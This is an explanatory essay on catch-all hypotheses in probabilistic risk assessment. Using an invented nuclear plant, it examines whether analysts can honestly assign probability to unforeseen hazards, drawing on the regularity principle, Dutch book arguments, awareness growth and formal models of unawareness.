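# Catch-all hypotheses and unforeseen hazards in probabilistic risk assessment

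## What is a catch-all in a risk model, and why add one?

Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) estimates how likely a complex system is to suffer an accident and how much harm the accident would do. Nuclear regulators and space agencies are among its main users. Analysts list the ways the system can fail, estimate the probability and consequences of each, and combine the results. Nobody can show that such a list is complete, so some analysts add a last entry for "anything else", called a catch-all, and give it a probability too. (Philosophers of science use the word in a related sense. Abner Shimony gave the name "catch-all hypothesis" to the claim that none of the stated hypotheses is true.) Adding the entry is easy, but it is much harder to settle whether analysts can honestly use it to represent hazards that no one has imagined.

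### How analysts build a PRA

A PRA of a nuclear plant begins with initiating events, meaning events that could cause an accident, such as a break in a pipe that carries cooling water to the reactor core. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), analysts estimate how often each initiating event happens, then suppose it has happened and work out every combination of further failures, or "sequence", that leads to a particular outcome, such as core damage. An event tree is a diagram of these sequences. It starts at the initiating event and forks at each system the plant needs in response, with one branch for success and one for failure. For each fork, the NRC explains, analysts draw a second diagram, a fault tree, which breaks the failure of that system down into failures of its parts.

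In an invented example, a cooling pipe at a plant breaks about once in ten years, a yearly frequency of 0.1, and an emergency pump must then start. The pump fails if its own machinery fails (probability 0.03) or if it has no electricity. It has no electricity only if the outside grid and the diesel generator both fail, each with probability 0.1. If the two fail independently, the probability of no electricity is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, and the pump's failure probability is about 0.03 + 0.01 = 0.04. The sequence "pipe breaks, pump fails" therefore has a yearly probability of about 0.1 × 0.04 = 0.004.

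Analysts repeat this for every sequence and add up the frequencies of those that end in the same outcome. For a reactor, the first total is the core damage frequency. Analysts then estimate what radioactive material would escape (the NRC calls this stage Level 2) and how much illness and land contamination would follow, given the weather, the population and the evacuation (Level 3).

All of this builds the total from scenarios that somebody has identified. In *A Bayesian Solution to Incompleteness in Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, Everett and Dezfuli (2018) point out that the standard calculation assumes the model is complete, so it systematically underestimates the probability of an accident. The analysts may have missed an initiating event, a way in which operators respond to one, or a third reason why the pump might not start. In each case the total is too low, and nothing in the arithmetic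 reveals the error.

### Kaplan and Garrick's "other" category

The catch-all entered the theory of risk analysis as a reply to a complaint. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, had set out to say exactly what the word "risk" means. A risk analysis, on their account, answers three questions: what can go wrong, how likely that is, and what the consequences would be. One answer to all three is a triplet $(s_i, p_i, x_i)$ of a scenario, its probability and its damage, and the risk is the whole set of them:

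$$R = \{(s_i, p_i, x_i)\}, \quad i = 1, 2, \ldots, N$$

They preferred the set to the common formula "probability times consequence" because the product equates a rare catastrophe with a frequent mishap. They also noted that each $s_i$ is a category. For example, "pipe break" covers breaks of many kinds and sizes. The categories should be mutually exclusive, so that no event belongs to two of them.

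Critics of the Reactor Safety Study, the NRC's 1975 assessment of accident risks at American commercial nuclear plants, complained that its list of scenarios was incomplete. In Kaplan and Garrick's paraphrase, the critics argue that the true list is infinite, while any analysis is finite. They worry about the scenarios that the analysts have not thought of, so no amount of further care will satisfy them.

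Kaplan and Garrick granted that risk analysis is incomplete but denied that this counts against building reactors. They argued that any alternative also needs a risk analysis, which will be incomplete too, so the limitation "applies to all branches" of the decision. This argument works only if the missing part is about equally large for every option. Everett and Dezfuli give reason to doubt that, because they note that the known causes of failure can be a small fraction of all causes, especially in new systems. A choice between a novel design and a familiar one may therefore depend on scenarios that neither analysis includes.

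Kaplan and Garrick's other reply has lasted. Since the $s_i$ are already categories, they added one more, $s_{N+1}$, defined to contain every scenario not on the list. The formula stays the same except that $i$ now runs to $N+1$, and the set of scenarios becomes "logically complete". They conceded that this looks like a logical trick, but thought it "a little bit more than a trick" because it replaces an emotional question about the things you have not thought of with a quantitative question about what probability the residual category should have.

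Kaplan and Garrick also believed that analysts could answer the new question in the ordinary way, from evidence. Analysts always know that no scenario of this type has occurred yet, because otherwise it would already be on the list. They can put that record, zero occurrences in all the plant-years so far, into Bayes' theorem (the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence) exactly as they would for a turbine fault. However, the zero may be misleading, because an industry with a long history of surprises will show zero occurrences for $s_{N+1}$, just like an industry with none, if analysts have moved each past surprise onto the list. The formula also includes the damage term $x_{N+1}$, but Kaplan and Garrick discuss only the frequency of the "other" scenarios, not how bad they would be.

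Kaplan (1997), in *The Words of Risk Analysis*, later wrote the definition with a subscript "c" after the bracket, for "complete", which he explained as meaning all the possible scenarios "or at least all the important ones". This makes completeness part of what "risk" means, and leaves the analyst to find out whether a given list of scenarios is complete. Everett and Dezfuli instead put catch-alls inside the fault tree. They add an event named "unknown failure causes" under a system and its subsystems, and join it to the known causes by an "or", so that the system fails if any known or unknown cause occurs.

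### What it means to leave something out

Every model leaves things out, often without harm. The statistician Leonard Savage explained why in *Foundations of Statistics* (Savage 1972, first published in 1954), which develops his theory of rational decision. The theory starts from "states of the world", each a description that leaves nothing relevant undescribed. At the extreme, a single state would cover the whole history of the universe. Nobody can make decisions on that scale, so people use a small world, a simplified set of possibilities that suits the problem. Savage said that he could not formulate criteria for choosing a small world and believed that the choice might be a matter of judgment and experience.

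Some later theorists read this as a strict limit on the theory. Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, reports that Savage thought it "utterly ridiculous" to apply the theory outside a small world. In the passage itself, Savage applies the phrase to a slightly different idea, that a person must now foresee every contingency and settle a policy for his whole life. The practical result is much the same, because the theory requires a list of possibilities made in advance, and people can make one only for modest problems.

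For risk analysis, it matters that Savage's small world is made by merging states of a larger one. His example is a box of a dozen eggs, one of them brown. Someone who cares only about the brown egg can use a world with two states, rotten and good. The state "the brown egg is rotten" covers 2¹¹ = 2,048 states of the larger world, since each of the other eleven eggs may be rotten or good. Merging blurs distinctions between states but does not remove any possibility. Savage treated dropping states altogether as a separate operation, which may be useful when the person regards those states as virtually impossible.

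Suppose that a risk model divides the coming year into two outcomes, "one of the listed accidents happens" and "none of them happens". Together they cover every possibility, but the second includes years in which the plant has an unlisted accident as well as years with no accident. If the analysts assign no damage to the second outcome and report the sum of the listed probabilities as the plant's risk, they treat "no listed accident" as "no accident". In effect, they give every unlisted accident a probability of zero.

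Savage later noted, in his discussion of small worlds, that what passes for a sure consequence in a small world is usually an uncertain prospect in the larger one. A man who buys a convertible seems to get a definite good, but how much he enjoys it depends on whether he gets his holiday in the sun or a sudden illness in the family. "No listed accident" is also an uncertain prospect, but the analysts have treated it as certain safety. The regularity principle, which requires giving every possible proposition a probability above zero, would rule out giving unlisted accidents zero probability. Even without that principle, few engineers would defend a literal zero if asked about it.

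### Which unknown hazards are at issue

People use the word "unknown" for at least three situations that call for different treatment. Often the hazard is familiar but its probability is uncertain. For example, analysts know that pipes break, but not whether the pipe at their plant breaks 0.05 or 0.2 times a year. The NRC calls this parameter uncertainty in NUREG-1855, its guidance on uncertainty in PRA. Analysts handle it by spreading probability over the possible values and carrying that spread through the calculation. In the invented case, the yearly probability of "pipe breaks, pump fails" would range from 0.002 to 0.008. No catch-all is needed here because the hazard is already on the list.

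At other times the analysts know of a hazard and leave it out. The NRC's examples include a plant with no earthquake analysis, a decision not to model accidents while the reactor is shut down, and a team without the resources to study the fires that an earthquake might start. Analysts can remedy such an omission by extending the model, or by calculating an upper bound to show that the missing item could not matter much. Both remedies require someone to identify the missing item.

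The remaining case, and the only one considered here, is a hazard that no one has thought of. *Savage's Theorem Under Changing Awareness* (Dietrich 2018) gives the example of a planner who chooses where on an island to build a nuclear power plant and fails to foresee a tsunami. If he had considered tsunamis in general but not their direction, his set of possibilities would only be coarse, like the two-state world of the brown egg. Because he did not consider them at all, the set fails to cover everything that can happen. Dietrich also distinguishes what people deliberately set aside or mistakenly overlook from what they are unable in principle to imagine, such as undiscovered phenomena. The planner's gap may be a mere oversight that any oceanographer could correct. Kaplan and Garrick made a similar point with the example of a man who saw no risk in reaching into his mailbox because he didn't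 know that somebody had put a rattlesnake in it, while anyone who knew about the snake did see the risk. Asking more people reduces the number of overlooked hazards that somebody already knows about, but the hazards that nobody knows about are harder to address.

Engineers tend to treat the last two situations as one. Their term "completeness uncertainty" covers everything that a risk model leaves out. *Uncertainty in External Hazard Probabilistic Risk Assessment (PRA)* (Bensi, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2022) calls these omissions "known unknowns" and "unknown unknowns". The NRC makes the same distinction but applies it inconsistently, since its examples of known omissions include phenomena that analysts left out because nobody had recognised that they might exist. Kaplan and Garrick's "other" category also mixes the two, because it holds every unlisted scenario, including the earthquake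 that the team had no money to study. This matters because an analyst can easily defend a positive probability for "other" by citing the earthquake, but that defence does not extend to hazards that nobody can name.

### A plant with four entries

The invented plant can now have a full list. Its analysts find three hazards and add a catch-all.

| Entry | Yearly probability |
|---|---|
| Pipe break followed by pump failure | 0.004 |
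| Fire | 0.003 |
| Flood | 0.001 |
| Catch-all: any serious accident not listed above | 0.002 |
| Total | 0.010 |

The example assumes that the entries are mutually exclusive, so their probabilities add. (Everett and Dezfuli instead treat known and unknown causes as independent and subtract the overlap. With these numbers, the overlap is 0.008 × 0.002 = 0.000016, and the total would be 0.009984.) The example also assumes that the analysts have not knowingly left anything out, so the 0.002 is entirely for hazards that no one has thought of.

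Adding the catch-all raises the total from 0.008 to 0.010, or from an average of one serious accident in 125 years to one in 100 years. If a regulator licenses only plants below 0.009, this small increase is enough to make the plant fail.

The analysis supports only the claim that an accident of one of these three kinds has a yearly probability of 0.008. Under the heading "yearly probability of a serious accident", a reader would take 0.008 as the chance of any serious accident and the remaining 0.992 as the chance of a safe year. A more specific heading would be accurate, but it would not tell the people who live near the plant how likely a serious accident of any kind is, which is what they want to know. The total of 0.010 is an estimate of that, but the four numbers in it do not all have the same sort of backing, as a reader will probably suppose. An engineer who doubts the 0.004 can go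 back to the pipe records and the pump tests and rework the fault tree. The 0.002, which makes up a fifth of the total, has no fault tree behind it.

### What "honestly" requires

Everett and Dezfuli describe a model that includes unknown causes as a "more honest accounting" of what the analysts know. This is a fair criticism of the bare 0.008, which implies that the risk from unknown causes is zero, because few analysts believe that. But replacing the zero with a positive number does not automatically make the model honest. The analysts must also be able to explain what the catch-all means, base its size on evidence, and avoid suggesting in their report that they know more than they do.

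The demand for a meaning starts with the question of what the 0.002 is a probability of. Analysts could answer "an accident that is not on our list", but that may be too vague if they cannot say what would count as evidence for such an accident or how much damage to expect from it.

An estimate is responsive to evidence if some possible findings would raise it and others would lower it. Somebody should be able to explain why 0.002 is a better estimate than 0.0002 or 0.02. Forty years without an incident, or the discovery of a fourth hazard next spring, should change the estimate in a way that the analysts can justify. If they would have kept 0.002 whatever happened, they should say that the figure is a convention.

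Analysts can make a sensible guess of 0.002 and still report it badly. If they print only the total, readers cannot tell that a fifth of it is the catch-all, which has no fault tree behind it. Listing the catch-all on a separate line, with a sentence on where the number came from, lets readers decide how much weight to give it.

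## Does the regularity principle justify a positive probability for the catch-all?

The invented plant's analysts have no fault tree to support their catch-all of 0.002. They might appeal instead to the regularity principle, which requires of a rational person that, for any proposition $A$:

$$\text{if } A \text{ is possible, then } P(A) > 0$$

Analysts who accept the principle, and who admit that an accident of some unlisted kind is possible, seem committed to a positive catch-all.

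Whether regularity applies to the catch-all depends largely on what "possible" means. Alan Hájek, in *Staying Regular?*, counts Rudolf Carnap, David Lewis and Savage among those who have suggested or advocated regularity, and he shows that the principle fails on some readings of the word. "Clinton is the number 17" involves no logical contradiction, yet a person may rationally give it zero probability because she can tell without any evidence that it is false. The universe might also have contained no thinking beings, but nobody thinking about that possibility should suspect that it is actual. Hájek argues that the most plausible version counts a proposition as possible for a person if, roughly, she is not certain that it is false. Kenny Easwaran (2014) adopts a similar reading in *Regularity and Hyperreal Credences*. This reading suits risk analysis because analysts only have to admit that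 they are not certain an unlisted accident won't happen, without having to prove that one could.

### Why zero looks like a mistake

The best-known defence of regularity concerns learning. Bayes' theorem gives a hypothesis $H$, after evidence $E$, the probability

$$P(H \mid E) = \frac{P(E \mid H)\,P(H)}{P(E)}$$

If $P(H)$ is zero, it stays zero after conditioning on any evidence that had a positive probability. Lewis objected in 1980, in a passage that Easwaran quotes, that someone who started with such a probability would "stubbornly refuse to believe" some propositions no matter how strong the evidence for them.

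Suppose that the plant's instruments pick up an odd vibration that is 1,000 times more likely if an unlisted accident is on its way than if none is. Analysts who started with a probability of 0.002 for such an accident should now raise it to about two thirds, but those who started at zero will stay there, even after a hundred more vibrations. If the accident then happens, updating on it would require them to divide by $P(E) = 0$, so Bayes' theorem gives no answer.

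Lewis demanded regularity only of a person's initial probabilities, those she has before any evidence. With that restriction, the principle would give the plant's analysts little reason to assign the catch-all a positive probability, since they start with decades of evidence. Greco (2025), in *Humility and Complexity*, finds the restriction hard to defend because people sometimes become certain of things that are false. Someone who knows this about herself beforehand has no good reason to disregard it once she has become certain.

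A second defence uses bets. In a "Dutch book", a person accepts several bets that each look fair to her but together guarantee a loss. *The Dutch Book Argument for Regularity* (2018) describes a milder version, an "almost-Dutch book", for anyone who gives zero probability to something possible. If the fair price of a bet is its stake times the probability of winning, analysts who give an unlisted accident zero probability should be willing to promise, free of charge, to pay £1 if one happens, although they could lose £1 and could not gain anything. *On Falling Short of Strict Coherence* (Hacking, 1968) quotes Shimony's earlier definition based on the same idea, which says that a person's betting rates are strictly incoherent if she could accept a series of bets at those rates that might lose her money and could not win her any.

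Analysts who have never mentioned unlisted accidents may object that they assigned these no probability, rather than a probability of zero. *The Dutch Book Argument for Regularity* answers this objection with a "full" version of the principle, which requires that a person's probabilities can be extended to every combination of her propositions without giving zero to any that is possible. Suppose that the plant's analysts assign 0.008 to both "a serious accident this year" and "a listed accident this year". They have said nothing about unlisted accidents, but because the two numbers are equal, any extension must give unlisted accidents a probability of zero. The analysts should then be willing to sell, for £8, a bet that pays £1,000 if there is any serious accident, and to buy, for £8, a bet that pays £1,000 if there is a listed one. The bets cancel if there is no accident or a listed one,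 but after an unlisted accident the analysts owe £1,000 and collect nothing.

Greco reaches the same conclusion from the axioms. The whole set of outcomes in a model must have probability 1, so "none of the above" must have probability zero. A poker player whose model contains only the 52 standard cards therefore assigns probability zero to her opponent holding an "earl of quills". She never considered that card individually, but she has ruled out nonstandard cards as a class.

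The plant's analysts can avoid assigning the catch-all a probability only if they also decline to give a total probability of a serious accident. They could report only that the total is "at least 0.008". Hájek calls such missing probabilities "probability gaps". He counts both gaps and zero probabilities as violations of regularity, and argues that both can be rational.

### Outcomes that seem to deserve zero

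The usual objection to regularity comes from infinite sets. Easwaran imagines a dart that is equally likely to land anywhere on a board, and considers the chance that its exact centre hits the vertical line through the middle. A strip around that line, one hundredth as wide as the board, has a probability of about 1/100, and the line can't be more probable than the strip that contains it. Narrower strips give smaller limits, so the probability of the line must be less than $1/n$ for every positive whole number $n$. Zero is the only non-negative real number that small, so the line has probability zero even though the dart could hit it.

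Lewis and Brian Skyrms replied by allowing infinitesimal probabilities, which are greater than zero but smaller than any positive real number. Hájek describes what followed as an arms race, in which defenders of regularity add more numbers and opponents respond with larger sets of outcomes. He thinks the opponents can always win. Alexander Pruss proved that some outcome must get probability zero whenever the set of outcomes is larger than the set of available probability values.

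In 2007, Timothy Williamson published an objection to regularity that uses a fair coin tossed once a day for ever. Let $x$ be the probability that it lands heads every day from today on, and $y$ the probability that it lands heads every day from tomorrow on. The two runs are alike in every relevant respect, so it seems that $x = y$. But the run from today needs one extra head, so $x = y/2$. Only $x = 0$ satisfies both equations, even if infinitesimal probabilities are allowed, because half of a positive infinitesimal is smaller than the whole. Defenders of regularity can answer that the two runs differ because one contains the other, but they then have to accept that the probability of an endless run of heads depends on the day it starts.

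Easwaran objects that infinitesimal probabilities are more finely graded than anyone's actual beliefs. He also thinks they are unnecessary, because the argument for them assumes that the probability number must express everything about a person's attitude, which he calls the "numerical fallacy". A probability model also contains a set of outcomes, and an outcome can belong to that set even if its probability is zero, so a person can consistently treat an outcome as possible and give it probability zero.

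These problems with infinity matter little for the plant's table, which has only a few rows. Pruss (2021), in *A Classical Way Forward for the Regularity and Normalization Problems*, notes that endless coin tosses and continuous spinners do not come up in scientific practice. He argues that ordinary probabilities can keep "enough" regularity for the cases that do. Greco also sets the infinite cases aside.

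Easwaran's answers to the two defences are more relevant, because they would apply to a finite list. On learning, he points out that Bayes' theorem breaks down at zero only if one defines conditional probability as a ratio. Karl Popper instead treated conditional probabilities as basic, so a person who follows him can give zero to the dart's hitting the line and still know exactly what she would believe if it did. This helps an engineer less than it helps the dart-thrower, because even on Easwaran's account, only evidence that had probability zero can raise a hypothesis from zero. A vibration in a power plant has a positive probability, so analysts who started at zero would still ignore that warning and could change their minds only after the accident.

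On betting, Easwaran denies that people must accept a bet at exactly its fair price. The expected gain at that price is zero, so a person may refuse a bet that she could lose but not win. His weaker rule still requires her to accept any bet at a better than fair price. Analysts who give unlisted accidents zero probability should therefore be willing to sell £1 billion of cover against them for a penny. So both defences survive for the kind of possibility that a catch-all represents, even if they fail for the possibility that a dart hits a particular point on a dartboard.

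### Betting your life on the list

Some philosophers would leave the catch-all out for a different reason. In *Beyond Uncertainty*, Steele and Stefánsson study limited awareness, in which a person cannot consider some relevant possibility in her decision because she lacks the concepts or it has slipped her mind. In a related 2021 paper, they proposed that a model of such a person should contain only the propositions she is aware of and their logical combinations. In their example, someone choosing a film has thought of thrillers and comedies but not dramas. When dramas occur to her, her set of possibilities expands.

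Chloé de Canson, in *On Algebra Relativisation*, argues that this proposal leads to absurdity. If "thriller" and "comedy" are the only genres in the model, then "thriller or comedy" covers every outcome, so the axioms of probability give it probability 1. Under standard decision theory, a person who gives a proposition probability 1 should bet anything on it, including her life. But someone who cannot name a third genre may be well aware that there could be one, and it would be mad for her to bet her life that there isn't. De Canson thinks the mistake is to confuse what a person can describe with what she takes to be possible. De Canson would include a catch-all whenever the person leaves open possibilities beyond those she can describe. She makes an exception for someone who positively believes that no other genre could exist, because that person would consider the bet safe.

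The parallel with risk assessment is close. If the plant's model contains only safe years and three hazards, its users are certain that any serious accident will be a pipe break, a fire or a flood. The lives of people nearby depend on the users being right, whether or not anyone consulted those people.

An earlier paper, *The Nature of Awareness Growth* (de Canson 2024), argues that the usual form of Bayesianism requires a catch-all. Probability theory requires a set of propositions that contains the negation of each member and the conjunction of any two. A model with the propositions "serious accident" and "listed accident" must therefore contain "serious accident, but not a listed one", which is the catch-all, even if nobody has given it a row in the table. However, this argument doesn't determine the catch-all's probability. If analysts give it zero, the listed possibilities still have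 probability 1 and the deadly bet still looks safe. Analysts need regularity or some actual evidence to justify a probability above zero.

Steele and Stefánsson do not seem to have answered the argument in print, but de Canson reports that their book gives part of an answer by allowing a "subjective catch-all" for people who suspect that they have left something out. She sees a tension with their earlier paper, which rejected catch-alls because nobody can articulate them. That objection concerns the content of catch-alls and needs separate treatment. She also points out that they would still give no catch-all to someone whose mind is momentarily closed to other genres. This disagreement matters for theories of rational belief but hardly affects the plant, because its analysts do suspect that their list is incomplete and so should have a catch-all on both views.

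Easwaran's paper contains a more damaging reply to arguments of this type. Williamson had suggested that anyone with probability 1 in a claim should, for a penny, agree to be tortured if the claim turned out false. Easwaran answers that the example also rules out probabilities just below 1. Suppose, for example, the film-goer values her life at £10 million and gives "some other genre" a probability of one in a billion. Her expected loss from betting her life on "thriller or comedy" is £10,000,000 × 0.000000001, or one penny. She should therefore take the bet for twopence, which is hardly more reasonable than taking it for nothing. Easwaran concludes that extreme stakes distort people's intuitions, so philosophers should test principles of belief with small bets.

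That may be good advice for testing a theory, but nobody can reduce the stakes of a reactor accident. The example still counts against someone who gives other genres zero probability, and almost as strongly against someone who gives them one chance in a billion. To refuse the bet for the right reason, she needs a probability that reflects how likely she is to have missed a genre, which a rule against zero does not provide.

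### What "above zero" leaves open

Even analysts who fully accept regularity have to ask which propositions it covers. Hájek distinguishes three ways a model can recognise a possibility. It can include outcomes in which the possibility comes true, count the possibility among the propositions that get probabilities (the event space), and give it a probability above zero. The plant's table has four kinds of accident, and "no serious accident" is a fifth outcome, so the event space contains 2⁵ = 32 propositions. The model is regular over this event space because the table's numbers give 31 of the propositions a positive probability and only the contradiction gets zero.

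Suppose that jellyfish can block the plant's cooling intake and that none of the analysts has thought of it. "Jellyfish block the intake" is not among the 32 propositions, so it has no probability in the model. On Hájek's preferred reading, regularity requires one only if the proposition is among those the analysts can be certain or uncertain about. A single positive row therefore satisfies the principle even though the jellyfish proposition has no probability.

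A defender of the catch-all can reply that the row covers the jellyfish without naming them. On de Canson's account of awareness growth, a person who discovers a new possibility divides her old catch-all into the new possibility and "something else still". The plant's analysts could later divide their 0.002 in this way, giving part of it to jellyfish and keeping part for whatever remains. If they had started at zero, every part would have to be zero too. This is a good reply, and it shows that a positive entry is useful, but the entry doesn't determine how to divide the probability. The jellyfish could get 0.0019 or a billionth of that, and the 0.002 would also have to cover every other hazard that might turn up. The analysts have reserved some probability for unimagined hazards as a group without forming a view about any one of them.

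The principle also sets no minimum for the catch-all's probability. One in a billion satisfies it as well as one in ten, and the choice can decide whether the plant opens. The regulator's limit is 0.009. A catch-all probability of one in a billion brings the total to 0.008000001, and the plant passes, while one in ten brings it to 0.108, which is twelve times the limit.

A tiny probability for the catch-all also brings back the problem that regularity was meant to solve. In the vibration example, evidence with a ratio of 1,000 to 1 raised the analysts' probability from 0.002 to about two thirds. If they had started at one in a billion, the same evidence would have raised it only to about one in a million, and they would probably have kept the plant running. For practical purposes, they would have been as stubborn as people who started at zero. In the extreme case, the catch-all gets an infinitesimal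 probability, which is positive but smaller than any positive ordinary number. This technically satisfies the principle, but it leaves the printed total at 0.008 to any number of decimal places. Easwaran shows that it also leaves people just as stubborn, because only evidence that itself had an infinitesimal probability can raise an infinitesimal to a substantial probability.

Defenders of regularity can fairly say they never claimed it would supply a specific number. Hájek presents the principle as a constraint on rational belief beyond the ordinary axioms of probability, and other considerations can narrow the range. In one of De Canson's examples, someone whose friend loves experimental literature can reasonably expect a wrapped book to be neither a novel nor a poetry collection, even if she cannot say what else it might be. In another, physicists who know how many past theories have failed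 may be confident that nobody has yet formulated the true one. If engineers have comparable evidence about missing hazards (whether they do is a question about methods of estimation), they can use it to argue for 0.002 over one in a billion. In that case, the evidence justifies the number without any appeal to regularity.

Regularity also requires a positive probability that some unlisted safeguard works, because analysts cannot be certain that they know every feature of the plant that would stop an accident. Suppose that unlisted safeguards would stop a quarter of the accidents that the model predicts from listed causes. The contribution from those causes then falls from 0.008 to 0.006, and adding 0.002 for unlisted hazards brings the total back to the original 0.008. With a slightly larger allowance for unlisted safeguards, accounting for incompleteness would lower the estimated risk.

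Unforeseen considerations sometimes favour a project. Steele and Stefánsson give the example of Iceland, which built its first hydropower plant in 1904, when imported coal was the obvious alternative. The decision-makers did not know one of the best reasons for choosing hydropower, that burning coal could harm the climate.

Analysts have two plausible reasons to add a row for unknown hazards without a matching deduction for unknown safeguards. Designers put most safeguards in on purpose, so they usually know about them, whereas nobody designs hazards such as jellyfish. A regulator may also have good reason to treat an overlooked hazard as a worse mistake than an overlooked safeguard. But these reasons depend on how people build power plants and what regulators should care about, and neither follows from the rule that possible propositions get positive probabilities. On its own, that rule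 implies that the catch-all's probability should not be zero, but it gives no reason to prefer 0.002 to any other positive number.

### Revising the model instead

Greco makes a similar objection, though with a different focus. He grants that giving the catch-all a positive probability might seem to satisfy regularity, but denies that it saves the spirit of the principle. He imagines a decision table with two actions, two named states and a catch-all state with a probability of 1%. The table shows a definite payoff for each action in each named state. A poker player's table, for example, might show that she wins the pot if she calls a bet and her opponent has worse cards. But she could call with the better cards and still lose, because her opponent might be so angry that he shoots her. The 1% does not cover this case, because her opponent having worse cards is one of the named states, and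 the table treats her win in that state as certain if she calls.

Risk models have the same weakness. If analysts enter "fire" with a fixed amount of damage, they rule out a fire with some consequence that nobody has imagined, and a catch-all for other kinds of accident does not help. They can reduce the problem by spreading probability over a range of damage for each entry. Greco argues against such repairs that people could close every gap only by describing states and actions in so much detail that together they determined every outcome, and the model would then be far too large to use. The plant's event space, for example, has 32 propositions for five outcomes and would have more than a thousand trillion for fifty. He concludes that regularity is a standard for ideal reasoners, and that insisting on it for human beings shows a lack of humility about what they can do.

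Greco instead proposes keeping the model small and being ready to replace it. When something happens that the model did not allow for, its users should go "back to the drawing board". One team might give unknown accidents a probability of 0.002 and then dismiss every odd instrument reading, while another has no catch-all but reopens its list of hazards whenever a reading makes no sense. On Greco's view the second team is the open-minded one, which seems right. He admits that his account is vague, because nobody has a good theory of when to revise a model or how to choose the next one.

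His proposal also relies on something prompting people to revise their model. This limitation matters more for a power plant than for a poker game, because the first sign of an unlisted hazard may be the accident itself. A regulator who has to decide this year whether to license the plant needs some allowance now for what the analysts have missed. A promise to reconsider later does not help her estimate whether the true total is nearer to 0.008 or to 0.108.

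## Can a hypothesis that no one can describe have a content, a likelihood and a cost?

The analysts have settled on 0.002 for the catch-all, but for every hazard in a risk model they also need a description of what would happen, a likelihood for the evidence (how probable a given alarm would be if there were a fire, for instance) and an estimate of the damage. The invented plant's analysts can supply all of these for a fire, but it is less clear that anyone can supply them for a hazard that nobody has imagined.

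### What "none of the above" means

An engineer who understands "fire", "flood" and "pipe break" seems to understand "a serious accident that is none of these", since the only addition is the word "none". De Canson defends this view. She argues that in ordinary Bayesian theory a catch-all is the complement of the listed propositions, just as "no rain" is the complement of "rain", and that there is no mathematical reason to treat some complements as defective. A person could equally have started with "dry" and made "not dry" the complement.

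Even so, many philosophers have thought that catch-alls are defective. De Canson reconstructs their argument from remarks by Wesley Salmon, Richard Bradley and others. The argument is that nobody can say which possibilities would make a catch-all true, so nobody can work out how it relates to the evidence, and without that there is no principled way to give it a probability. Salmon called the catch-all a hypothesis "only in a Pickwickian sense" because it stands for every hypothesis that scientists are not taking seriously, including those they have not thought of.

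These philosophers concluded that orthodox Bayesianism cannot handle awareness growth, in which someone considers a possibility for the first time. The orthodox theory assumes that the full set of possibilities is fixed, so a newly discovered hazard has to be split off from the catch-all. The theory therefore depends on catch-alls and is defective if they are.

De Canson denies that if nobody can spell out a hypothesis's content, nobody can say anything about its probability. Her examples of the wrapped book and the discarded physical theories are meant as counterexamples. She also doubts that anyone can explain what understanding is supposed to be missing. It can't be the ability to list every instance, because nobody can list every novel either. It also can't be the ability to recognise an instance, because the person with the wrapped book would recognise something that was neither a novel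 nor poetry. If a physicist tells a layman that the candidates for a fundamental theory are supersymmetry and quantum gravity, the layman understands these no better than "some other theory", yet nobody calls these named hypotheses defective.

Steele and Stefánsson object to what they call an objective catch-all, which covers every way the world might be other than those already listed. They argue that to understand a complement, a person has to grasp the whole from which she subtracts the list, and here the whole contains possibilities she cannot articulate. A modeller who knows more could include the catch-all on her behalf, but the model would then describe how her reasoning looks to the modeller, and Steele and Stefánsson want to know how she should reason herself. They do not object to vague propositions as such. Someone deciding whether to cycle or drive to work may consider "some unusual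 road incident" without asking whether it would be a collision or a flock of swooping magpies. They also accept a less ambitious "subjective" catch-all.

The plant's fourth row is of this modest kind, because its analysts subtract their three hazards only from "serious accidents at this plant this year", not from everything that could happen. They can define a serious accident by its result, such as damage to the reactor core, without mentioning a cause. If jellyfish blocked the cooling intake and the core melted, everyone would agree that the accident belonged in the fourth row. The row therefore has a clear enough meaning on either view.

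Defining the row by its result also limits it to familiar kinds of harm, though the causes may be unfamiliar. Early industrialists did not know that burning coal could warm the climate, and a catch-all for "serious accidents at the coal works" would not have covered the warming, because nobody would have counted it as an accident.

### An impossibility proof about unawareness

Economists have a different reason to doubt that a model can represent unimagined hazards. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (1998), in *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness*, studied the usual formal models of knowledge. Each model contains a set of states, and an event is a group of those states, such as all those in which jellyfish block the plant's intake. For each state, the modeller specifies which events a person knows to have happened and which she is unaware of. In one example, a man having a house built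 does not foresee that city regulations will rule out his planned driveway. He does not know that they will, and it would be absurd to say that he knows he does not know.

Dekel and colleagues turn this idea into three axioms:

- *Plausibility*: someone who is unaware of an event does not know that it has happened, and does not know that she does not know.
- *KU introspection*: nobody ever knows that she is unaware of a particular event.
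- *AU introspection*: someone who is unaware of an event is also unaware of being unaware of it.

The usual models also include *necessitation*, the assumption that people know whatever is true in every state, for example that either jellyfish block the intake or they do not.

Suppose that the plant's analysts are unaware of the jellyfish event, $J$. By AU introspection, they are also unaware of being unaware of $J$. By plausibility, it follows that they do not know that they do not know that they are unaware of $J$. But KU introspection makes "they do not know that they are unaware of $J$" true in every state, so by necessitation they must know it, which is a contradiction. With $K$ for "knows", $U$ for "is unaware of", $\neg$ for "not" and $\Omega$ for the set of all states, the argument is:

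$$U(J) \subseteq U(U(J)) \subseteq \neg K(\neg K(U(J))) = \neg K(\Omega)$$

Under necessitation, $\neg K(\Omega)$ contains no states, so there is no state in which the analysts are unaware of $J$ or of anything else. A weaker assumption hardly helps. Dekel and colleagues prove that if people need to know only the obvious truths about things they are aware of, such as "if there is a fire, there is a fire", then anyone who is unaware of one thing is unaware of everything and knows nothing.

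Dekel and colleagues trace the problem to two features of standard models. First, every state is a real possibility in which each proposition is either true or false. Second, whether a person knows a proposition, or is aware of it, depends only on the states in which it is true. The same states therefore have to describe the world for both the modeller and the person, although someone who has never thought of jellyfish has no descriptions that mention them. Dekel and colleagues suggest adding "subjective" states in which the jellyfish proposition is neither true nor false. Heifetz, Meier and Schipper (2004), in *Interactive Unawareness*, developed a more general model that allows for genuine unawareness among several people.

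Others think the standard models can still represent unawareness. Fritz and Lederman (2015), in *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness*, point out that the proof needs the axioms to hold in every state, including states that modellers add only to represent what a person considers possible. They construct a standard model with three states in which the axioms hold at the real state and the person there is unaware of something. They also prove their own impossibility result, which assumes that anyone aware of "A and B" is aware of A and of B. However, they doubt that assumption for some senses of "aware", which can mean anything from paying attention to something to having the concepts for it. Rathke (2023), in *On the state-space model of unawareness*, instead attributes the impossibility to necessitation, which a genuinely unaware person violates, and replaces it with a revised version.

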